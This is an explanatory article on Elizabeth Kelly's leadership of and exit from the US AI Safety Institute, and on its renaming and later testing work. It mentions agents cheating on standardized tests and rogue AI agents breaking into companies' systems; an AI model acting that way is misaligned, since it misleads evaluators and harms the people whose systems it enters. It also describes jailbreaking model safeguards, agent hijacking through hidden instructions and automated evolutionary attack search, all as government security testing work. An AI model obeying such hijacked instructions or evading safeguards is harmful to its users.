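# Elizabeth Kelly's departure from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025

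## The US AI Safety Institute and its first director

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the American government's office for testing advanced AI models. She ran it from February 2024 to early February 2025, and left about two weeks after President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had set much of its work. The office still exists, but its name changed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

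Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, at the US embassy in London, during the week of the first global AI Safety Summit. TIME later quoted her promise that it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Britain announced its own AI Safety Institute the next day. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that calibrates instruments, sells reference materials to manufacturers and helps industry agree on technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would do similar work for AI, developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing researchers with places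 to run evaluations.

### What the institute could and could not do

The institute could do research, publish advice, and test models whose makers agreed to testing. It had no power to license or block models, or to require their makers to give it access.

Kelly's fullest account of the mission is *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of her July 31, 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She called AISI "not a regulatory organization" and said its mission was to advance the science of AI safety. She said testing, guidance and research were meant to inform one another because so much about the models was still unknown, including why they produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work. She focused on frontier models, the most capable at the time, and left older kinds of AI, such as software that helps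 decide on loans or job applications, to the regulators who already had authority over lending and employment.

Gregory Allen, the interviewer, pressed Kelly on why the government needed such an office if companies already had good commercial reasons to be safe. She answered in part that the government has expertise the companies lack. The defense and intelligence agencies understand cyberattacks, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Health understand biological risks. She also pointed out that laboratories, nonprofits and research groups were each producing their own best practices, and that somebody had to settle on a common standard.

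In the CSIS interview, Allen and Kelly described one way the institute's voluntary guidance could change companies' behavior. Allen imagined a bank's technology chief reading the guidance and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that they follow it. Kelly agreed and noted that the federal government is a potential buyer too. Customers can influence companies this way, but only to the extent that they are willing to ask.

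The Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate office from the institute within the Commerce Department, handled the one compulsory part of the Biden administration's policy on frontier models. Biden's AI executive order used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Secretary require developers to report on the training of very powerful models, how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws). The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, about ten times what Kelly said the models then on the market had needed. The bureau proposed a rule in September 2024. The administration left office without finalizing it, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in January 2025.

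### Who created it

News reports often say that Biden's order created the institute. The text of the order does not support this.

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register (2023), on October 30, 2023, two days before Harris's speech. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines for developing AI safely. These included a generative AI supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI's risks, and another supplement to its guidance on secure software. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write procedures for red-teaming. None of these instructions mentions an AI Safety Institute, and NIST could have given them all to its existing staff. The order does call for an "Artificial Intelligence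 Safety and Security Board", but as an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security.

The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, created the institute at President Biden's direction, to "support the responsibilities" that his executive order had assigned to the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise says that Commerce set up the institute under longstanding authorities, and that it was not a direct product of the order. The order did supply the institute's first tasks. This arrangement was quick but also easy to reverse, since a later secretary could use the same authorities to reorganize the office.

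Only Congress could have made the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) harder to undo, and it had not passed a law establishing the institute. Ripon Advance reported that the spending package Biden signed in March 2024 included $10 million to get AISI started. But an appropriation pays for work over a limited period, while an authorizing statute would have given AISI duties that no president could remove alone. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined a letter from 50 groups asking the Senate Commerce Committee for such a statute. The Future of Life Institute (2024) compared two bills that would have provided one, but neither became law. Brookings therefore described AISI as existing "on a temporary basis".

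### Kelly and her team

Kelly came to the job from the White House, where she was special assistant to the president for economic policy at the National Economic Council. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), calls her "a driving force" behind the domestic parts of the AI order, especially those on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. She had also served in the Obama White House and on Biden's transition team, and between those roles she helped build United Income, a financial technology start-up that Capital One's investing arm bought. She had trained as a lawyer and worked in policy and business, so she had to rely on the people around her for technical expertise.

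Raimondo named Kelly director on February 7, 2024. In the announcement, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the first priority would be the tasks the executive order had given NIST. She also hoped to build the institute into "a long-term asset for the country and the world". A year later, the institute still existed, although the order had been revoked.

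The type of appointment Kelly held is less clear. The post did not require Senate confirmation, and Raimondo chose her for it. The government's printing office publishes a directory of federal leadership and political positions after each presidential election. The 2024 edition (GPO, 2024) lists NIST's head, Laurie Locascio, as a Senate-confirmed appointee, and below her lists political staff in communications and legislative affairs. Neither Kelly nor a director of the AI Safety Institute appears among the NIST entries. She may have been hired some other way, but the omission does not settle whether she was formally a political appointee. Her route to the job was political in the ordinary sense, since she moved from the president's staff to an office that carried out the president's order.

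Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer on the same day. She had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework and was a NIST veteran, so the institute's technical programs began under someone who knew the agency. Five more leaders followed on April 16, 2024, listed in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*:

| Person | Role |
|---|---|
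| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff |
| Rob Reich | Senior advisor |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement |

Christiano was the best-known name among AI researchers. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it toward the answers they prefer. Kelly cited him in the CSIS interview as evidence that a government office could recruit people of his caliber.

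### The record of 2024

The institute spent most of its early months setting up. A consortium of outside organizations started in February 2024 and had about 280 members by the summer, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups, and firms in health care and finance. In May, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo published the institute's strategy and announced a plan to link it with similar bodies abroad (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

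NIST released four publications in support of the order on July 26, 2024, the day the order's 270-day period ended, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three were final: the supplements on generative AI and on secure software, and a plan for international work on AI standards. The fourth, the institute's own draft, set out seven objectives and 21 practices for keeping people from deliberately misusing developers' powerful models, for example to mount cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. Kelly told CSIS that a final version would follow later that year, but the institute instead released a second draft in January 2025.

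The institute needed the companies most for testing. At the time of the interview, Kelly could point only to general promises of outside testing, which the leading developers had made in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced firmer agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. These were also voluntary, so no law obliged either company to sign or to continue. When Kelly left, Insurance Journal (2025) put the agreements first in its account of her work as director.

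The first results came in the autumn from pre-deployment testing, in which AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. The two institutes measured how much each model could do in biology, cyberattack tasks, and software engineering and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and in most cases the American testers got past them using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). The institutes published their reports only after the models were released, Sonnet's in November and o1's in December, so the companies could learn from the tests before release but the public could not. The companies retained the decision to release the models.

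A White House national security memorandum of October 2024 expanded the institute's role, making it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and requiring it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* argued that the institute's resources were badly inadequate for these duties. The United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. In the CSIS interview, Allen put the British institute's funding at £50 million (around $65 million) a year, compared with the $10 million that Congress had provided for the American one. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the American institute had about 30 staff in January 2025, with offices in Washington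 and San Francisco.

The international network's first meeting was also in San Francisco, on November 20 and 21, 2024, after Trump had won the presidential election. The network's members were nine countries and the European Union. Kelly had joked in July that its purpose was to "bring the nerds together". Ministers had already made promises at earlier summits, and she wanted technical staff to compare methods so that a test result in one country would mean the same thing in another.

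### What the revocation left standing

In December 2024, Commerce Department officials prepared papers for the incoming administration. The department's *Briefing Materials* (2025) made the case for the institute in terms a Republican team might accept, arguing that safety creates trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption speeds up innovation. Kelly had made almost the same argument at CSIS. According to the papers, the department would next finish the tasks in Biden's order and continue setting up AISI. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, which removed the basis for finishing those tasks.

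Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that rescinding the order did not legally undo the creation of the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained in January that the staff would keep working unless the president told Commerce to change course. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either, and the October memorandum was still in place.

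Commerce had described the institute from the first day as a means of carrying out Biden's AI order, and Kelly had called the order's tasks her first priority. Trump's replacement order, in the Federal Register (2025), told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions that agencies had taken under the old one. That plainly covered much of the guidance from 2024. Whether it covered the institute itself was open to argument, because Commerce had created it under other powers. Either way, the administration could close or remake the institute through the Commerce Secretary, and no statute prevented this.

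## Kelly's departure and the staff cuts reported after it

Kelly was still director when Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and she stayed for another sixteen days. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, sent agencies a memo about probationary employees. OPM suggested that agencies consider firing them, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional. Probationary employees are mostly people in the first year or two of a federal job, though some have recently changed agencies or become managers. The government can dismiss them much more easily than established staff. Ball wrote that virtually everyone at the institute, which was barely a year old, was on probation.

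On January 23 Trump signed an order replacing Biden's. It directed his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, including the work of Kelly's office. The office's staff were also easy to fire.

### Her exit

Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving on Wednesday, February 5. Dastin, who reported the news for Reuters, wrote that her exit left the young institute's direction under Trump uncertain. Kelly sounded confident, writing that "AISI's future is bright and its mission remains vital", according to Insurance Journal. In another passage, which Meyer quoted, she said that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill and expertise, and that she looked forward to its work "in the months and years ahead". People tend to write kindly about a workplace they are leaving, so the post is weak evidence of what she expected.

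Neither passage gives a reason for Kelly's departure, and she did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted her strong ties to the Biden administration. Those ties make her departure after a change of president unsurprising, but Whitford did not say they caused it.

The best evidence that Kelly chose to leave comes from Rob Reich, the Stanford political scientist who had been one of her senior advisors. In a talk on March 12, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) said that, to the best of his knowledge, Kelly and a few others had left voluntarily for other opportunities. His own last day was January 17, so he was not there when she resigned.

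Reich's reasons for his own exit show that a person can leave "voluntarily" and still leave partly because of an election. He had seriously considered staying, but he was at the institute on sabbatical, had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching, and could not tell in January what would happen to the office. Kelly may have reasoned similarly, although nothing she said in public confirms it.

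The press first reported plans for layoffs at NIST two weeks after Kelly left, so those reports cannot explain her decision. The OPM memo did come before her decision, and she may have known by February that her staff were vulnerable. No published account connects her departure to the layoffs.

### The Paris summit

On February 6, the day after Kelly left, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* reported that the administration had canceled plans to send officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including the institute's technical staff, to the AI Action Summit. This was the first public sign of how the new administration would treat the institute. About 100 countries were due to attend the summit on February 10 and 11. Vice President JD Vance would lead the US delegation, with Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan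 from the White House science office.

The cancellation covered two whole departments, so it does not show that anyone singled out the institute. It was still a sharp change for an office that the Biden administration had promoted at both earlier summits.

In his speech on February 11, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He also said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, among other things. Within days, Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Vance was speaking about regulation, and Kelly's institute had never regulated anyone. But it had "safety" in its name, and Axios (2025)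 reported that observers took the speech as a sign that its focus would change even if it kept all its staff.

### The forecast cuts and the real ones

On February 19, two news organizations reported that NIST was about to dismiss its probationary staff. Axios put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The cuts also covered more than half of the staff distributing subsidies and two-thirds of those working on research programs under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law meant to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the AI Safety Institute "is gutted".

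Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more guarded. It gave a similar total, "as many as roughly 500", and said that some employees had already received verbal notice. But some of its sources said that nobody had made a final decision on the scope, and it reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Two days later, a legal commentator wrote that Trump had "announced" plans to dismiss 497 people, although the number had come from anonymous sources.

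On February 27, a federal judge in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire people. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) reported that the National Science Foundation responded by reinstating 84 probationary employees with back pay. On March 3, AIP still could not tell whether the NIST layoffs would go ahead.

The firings went ahead that day, but the Commerce Department dismissed only 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one-seventh of the number forecast. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that the 73 included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS Act that had let NIST recruit scientists, engineers and other professionals. The two descriptions differ slightly, because people hired under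 those provisions did not necessarily work in the CHIPS offices. One employee affected by the firings complained to a reporter that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it".

None of these reports explains why the number fell so far. The ruling may have made officials more cautious, but the department still fired 73 people afterward. OPM revised its memo only on March 4, the day after the firings, to make clear that it was not ordering dismissals.

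The institute itself seems to have lost very few people. Ball wrote that the threat to it "did not come to fruition". Reich, speaking nine days after the firings, said that as far as he knew the cuts had not reached it and the great majority of the people hired under Biden still worked there. Neither gave a number. The institute had about 30 staff in January, so a director, a senior advisor and "a few other people" would be a noticeable share of its staff, but all the departures Reich described were resignations. If the institute lost anyone on March 3, Axios's account implies that they did not have a technical job.

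The White House had told agencies to submit plans for large-scale layoffs by March 13 and a second set of plans by April 14. These layoffs could also have affected the remaining staff, including established employees.

### What people made of it

Most of the reactions date from the twelve days between the forecast and the firings, when it was reasonable to expect that the institute would soon lose nearly all its staff. Meyer wrote in Fortune on February 20 that the institute seemed "effectively done for". He noted that most of its staff were on probation and that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head, because NIST's director had also left at the start of the year. He saw the expected cuts, Vance's speech and the renaming of the British institute as part of a wider turn away from AI safety. The staffing prediction proved wrong within two weeks, but his observation about the wider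 turn did not depend on it.

Axios said it was too early to say whether the institute's staff were at risk because they worked on AI safety or because they were the easiest people to fire. The events of March 3 favor the second explanation, since the administration could have emptied the office but did not.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argued that laying off the newest employees was wrong for this office, whatever its merits elsewhere. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he wrote that the government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts were recent hires from the private sector, and the layoffs would remove most of the people who understood the subject. He asked the administration for exceptions and reminded it that Elon Musk, whose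 Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was driving the cuts, had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI and talked of making it "safety-focused" again.

Frazier (2025), a legal commentator who described the plan for cuts as "announced", argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the cuts conflicted with the aim of Trump's January order, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He argued that the government was already short of people who understood AI, and that firing the ones it had would make it harder to recruit more. He also thought that a weaker federal government would encourage states to write their own AI laws, and that the resulting patchwork would slow the industry down.

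Frazier considered the objection that removing cautious staff might speed up AI development. He answered that NIST carries out policies that others set, so firing its experts removes skill without changing direction. This is a good argument about NIST in general but a weaker one about the institute. Frazier conceded that cuts there were less surprising, because Biden had created it to pursue an approach that Trump rejected. He also overstated the scale by writing of losing "500 AI experts", when many of the forecast cuts were to people who worked on semiconductor programs.

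Not all Republicans were as hostile to the institute as Vance's speech might suggest. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" model based on standards, as in cybersecurity. He had also promised to review the department's AI work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill that would keep the institute under a new name. Jim Secreto, who had been Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would need technical staff to carry it out.

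Ball disliked Biden's approach but argued for keeping the institute. He thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, which made the subject unmanageable and partisan. But he believed the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophes, and he knew of nothing they had published that he would call "woke". He thought it was plainly the government's business to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and he cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The institute already had experts and testing agreements, and it had no power to regulate. Ball argued that if Trump closed it, the government would have to build the same thing again.

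He also wanted the institute to do more, by building tools to test how reliably AI performs real tasks. He imagined a hospital's technology chief who is considering an AI system for updating patient records and whose regulator offers only vague advice. With such tools, the hospital could judge the system and the regulator could write a measurable rule. The institute proposed in Hyperdimensional resembles the one Kelly had described at CSIS, with customers relying on common tests.

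Reich was also cautiously hopeful. The institute had concentrated on national security risks, which he thought should interest Trump's officials as much as Biden's. Companies also had their own reason to keep cooperating, since outside testing let them say that they were not the only ones evaluating their models. But he worried that the "blunt force" of cutting probationary employees everywhere might destroy the institute by accident.

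Industry groups also objected to the firings, though mainly on behalf of NIST as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported two joint letters in the week after March 3. In the first, the Telecommunications Industry Association and several cybersecurity groups asked Lutnick to reconsider. In the second, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and others warned that shrinking NIST would hurt the American AI industry's ability to lead. The groups were acting partly out of self-interest, since companies and their trade associations rely on NIST's standards, but their letters meant that the opposition extended well beyond people worried about AI catastrophes.

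### Kelly's move to Anthropic

Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a gossipy newsletter item about Democrats at the company. It said she arrived after two years in the White House and left out her year at the institute. That year makes the move delicate because, under Kelly, the institute had signed a testing agreement with Anthropic and tested one of its models before release. She started work at Anthropic within two months of leaving the institute.

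She became Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, a job not closely related to that testing. Her December 2025 Fortune article, *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), gives this title. By then the company had worked with more than 100 organizations on using AI in the nonprofit sector. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* lists the team's four areas as global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education.

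Federal law did not forbid the move. Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they participated personally and substantially. That would probably have kept Kelly from representing Anthropic in dealings with the government over the 2024 testing agreement, but it left her free to work for the company. Section 208 requires officials still in office to stay out of matters that affect the finances of a company while they are negotiating for a job there. Whether that rule applied to Kelly depends on when her talks with Anthropic began, which The Daily Beast did not report.

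The criticism that followed was about Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials as a group. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hiring had aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration. By June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, which she described as a shift. The criticism continued in March 2026, when the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks attacked the company over its former Biden officials. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog, reported his attack with approval.

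The Revolving Door Project, a group on the left that tracks officials who move between government and business, raised a different objection. It worries that companies hire former officials for their influence, and that these people may return to power in a future Democratic administration. It counted 98 former senior Biden staff across the AI industry, and 14 people who had gone to Anthropic from the White House and federal departments, including Commerce. It acknowledged that the Trump administration may have pushed out some nonpolitical officials who had meant to stay in government. Kelly was not one of them if Reich was right that she left voluntarily.

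## The renaming of the institute

The Trump administration's first idea for a new name kept the word "safety". On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported the plan, citing two sources. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

### Lutnick's statement

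Five days later, on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a plan to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" appears in his announcement, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), only as part of the old name.

Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" used "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The department also expected the change to help it use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand fast-developing American and foreign AI systems and find threats in them.

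Lutnick's complaint fits poorly with an institute that had no power to regulate anyone, and he gave no examples. In the same statement, he promised that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted the center to uphold national security standards but also wanted to free innovators from them.

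### The duties compared

The statement gave the center six tasks. The table below compares them with the institute's earlier aims and the list on the office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as of November 2026. The 2024 column combines the founding announcement, Kelly's public statements and the work the institute did.

| Subject | 2024 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
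|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with companies | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Same |
| Risks | Reducing models' risks in general; tests in biology, cyberattacks, software engineering and AI development | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
| Guidance | Safe development; preventing misuse | Security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards | Same |
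| AI-generated content | Watermarking and authentication | Not listed | Not listed |
| Foreign systems | Published tests covered American models | Compare US and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other agencies | Drew on their security expertise | Develop and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security, intelligence and White House science officials | Same |
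| Work abroad | Common testing methods with allied institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of AI standards | Same |
| Home | NIST | NIST | NIST |

The center kept much of the institute's role. It would remain part of NIST, sign voluntary agreements, and test models. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a role very close to the one Biden's national security memorandum had given the institute in October 2024. Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, repeated these assurances to the agency's advisory committee a week after the statement (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

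The phrase "demonstrable risks" narrowed the mission, at least on paper. It seems to exclude dangers that nobody can yet show in a test, and it leaves little room for concerns like biased algorithms, which the Biden administration had also treated as part of AI safety. The change was smaller in practice because Kelly's testers had already concentrated on biology and cyberattacks, and the words "such as" allow the center to add other risks.

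The biggest additions concern other countries. Two of the six tasks deal largely with foreign AI. The center is to compare American and adversary systems and track how widely people adopt foreign ones, and to look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control). The international task also has a new purpose. Kelly wanted countries to agree on how to test models, while Lutnick wanted the center to represent American interests against foreign rules. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described the international focus as new, but also reported that Kelly's institute had talked with allied countries about a level playing field for companies.

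Watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so people can identify it, disappeared from the list. Kelly had named it as a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov. But NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate and much older part of the agency, was still evaluating ways to detect deepfakes in 2026.

### Two readings of the change

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the new name signaled a shift away from "safety" but the office's main role was "more or less the same". Advocates of AI oversight were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed it to support from both parties.

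Carvao came to a different view in a second opinion piece a month after the announcement, calling the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He saw a shift from AI governance concerned with long-term risks and public accountability to governance that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

The table supports FedScoop's account of the daily work. A scientist who tested models for dangerous biological knowledge under Kelly could have done the same job under Lutnick's list. Carvao is more persuasive on the purpose of the work, because the new tasks are about competition with China and resistance to foreign regulation. But "above all" goes too far. An administration that cared only about speed would have had little reason to keep an office that tests whether American models can help with chemical weapons. Carvao's contrast also makes the old institute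 look a little better than it was, since the public saw its test results only after the models were released.

Later evidence helps Carvao somewhat. In slides for NIST's advisory committee dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to favor American AI
- tracking competition with China
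- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The list does not mention protecting the public from American models, although the center's tests still served that purpose.

### The center's work

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. NIST counted over 25 that named it and matched several to the center's work. These included developing the science of measuring AI models, keeping national security tests up to date, and publishing guidance so that other agencies could evaluate AI systems themselves. The plan also called for research on whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and for the center to help write security standards for AI data centers.

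One of the plan's recommendations was for NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks" in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. Dean Ball had asked for something similar in March 2025, when he imagined tools that would let a hospital judge an AI system. By March 2026, NIST and the White House science office were holding online roundtables on what kept hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting AI. NIST hoped to turn the answers into a list of evaluation projects for the center.

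The center also evaluated Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's. One conclusion in NIST's slides is titled "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The Action Plan had called for such evaluations, and Kelly's institute had published nothing like them.

The center's later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more like an ordinary safety evaluation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated July 8, 2026, the center judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out only four months earlier.

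NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a summary published on July 17, reported mixed findings on the model's safeguards. They did not stop the model from helping to develop cyberattack tools, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. The center added that resistance to jailbreaking matters less for an open-weight model, because people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards however strong they are.

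Kelly's testers had tried to break Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in much the same way. The institute now also used the results of such tests to compare China with the United States.

#### Tests and standards for agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, became another large part of the work. One danger is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. To test agents, the center built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models.

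The center then built a system that automates the attacks through an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks and develops the more successful ones further. Many security tests use a fixed set of attacks, which can make a model look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts. The system measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST reported that it found strong attacks against leading models, and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

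Some of this work began under Biden. NIST's slides credit the center with a January 2025 technical post on agent hijacking, which the office published while Kelly was director and its name still included "safety".

In 2026 the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents. It asked the public how developers should secure agents and measure the risks, and received about 400 replies. It also held a workshop on classifying how agents use tools, and planned to publish guidelines on agent security. In related research, it studied how agents cheat on standardized tests, which is a problem for any office that relies on such tests.

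#### Agreements with companies

By March 2026, the center had three agreements with frontier AI companies, compared with the two that Kelly's institute had announced in August 2024. It also had agreements with its British counterpart and with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. According to the slides, such agreements gave the center access to models before and after release and let it share results confidentially with developers so that they could improve their safeguards. The companies also waived their terms of service so that the center's staff could jailbreak models and look for security flaws.

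A second kind of agreement gave the center access to private benchmarks and to data on how AI was spreading. The partners included METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI capabilities, as well as the research organization RAND, the company Scale AI and several universities. The consortium that started under Kelly also continued, with more than 290 members.

### The June 2026 access framework

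The center had a smaller role in the administration's main policy on testing models before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows for up to 30 days of access before a company releases a model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

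The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. They had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design the framework with developers. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order required the three to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but it did not name the center. It also ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

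Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finalized the framework by early August. Rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems weeks earlier.

The arrangement was a setback for the center. In March, NIST had described it as the "central hub" for testing models across the government. The center chaired a task force on AI and national security that included the NSA and CISA, and three months later Trump put those two agencies in charge of the new framework. One practical reason was that the new cyber tests were classified, and Lutnick's list of tasks for the center included only unclassified evaluations. The center could still contribute through NIST or its own agreements with companies. But it was no longer the obvious place for a company to take a new model, though its web page still described it as industry's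 primary point of contact.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The second renaming came from a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

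On September 29, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the order applied the term to everything US law already defined as AI. Old rules, contracts and grants were exempt. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

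The Commerce Department said on its web page *Super Intelligence* that the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and that it was updating its communications as directed. NIST had renamed its general AI page by the day after the order.

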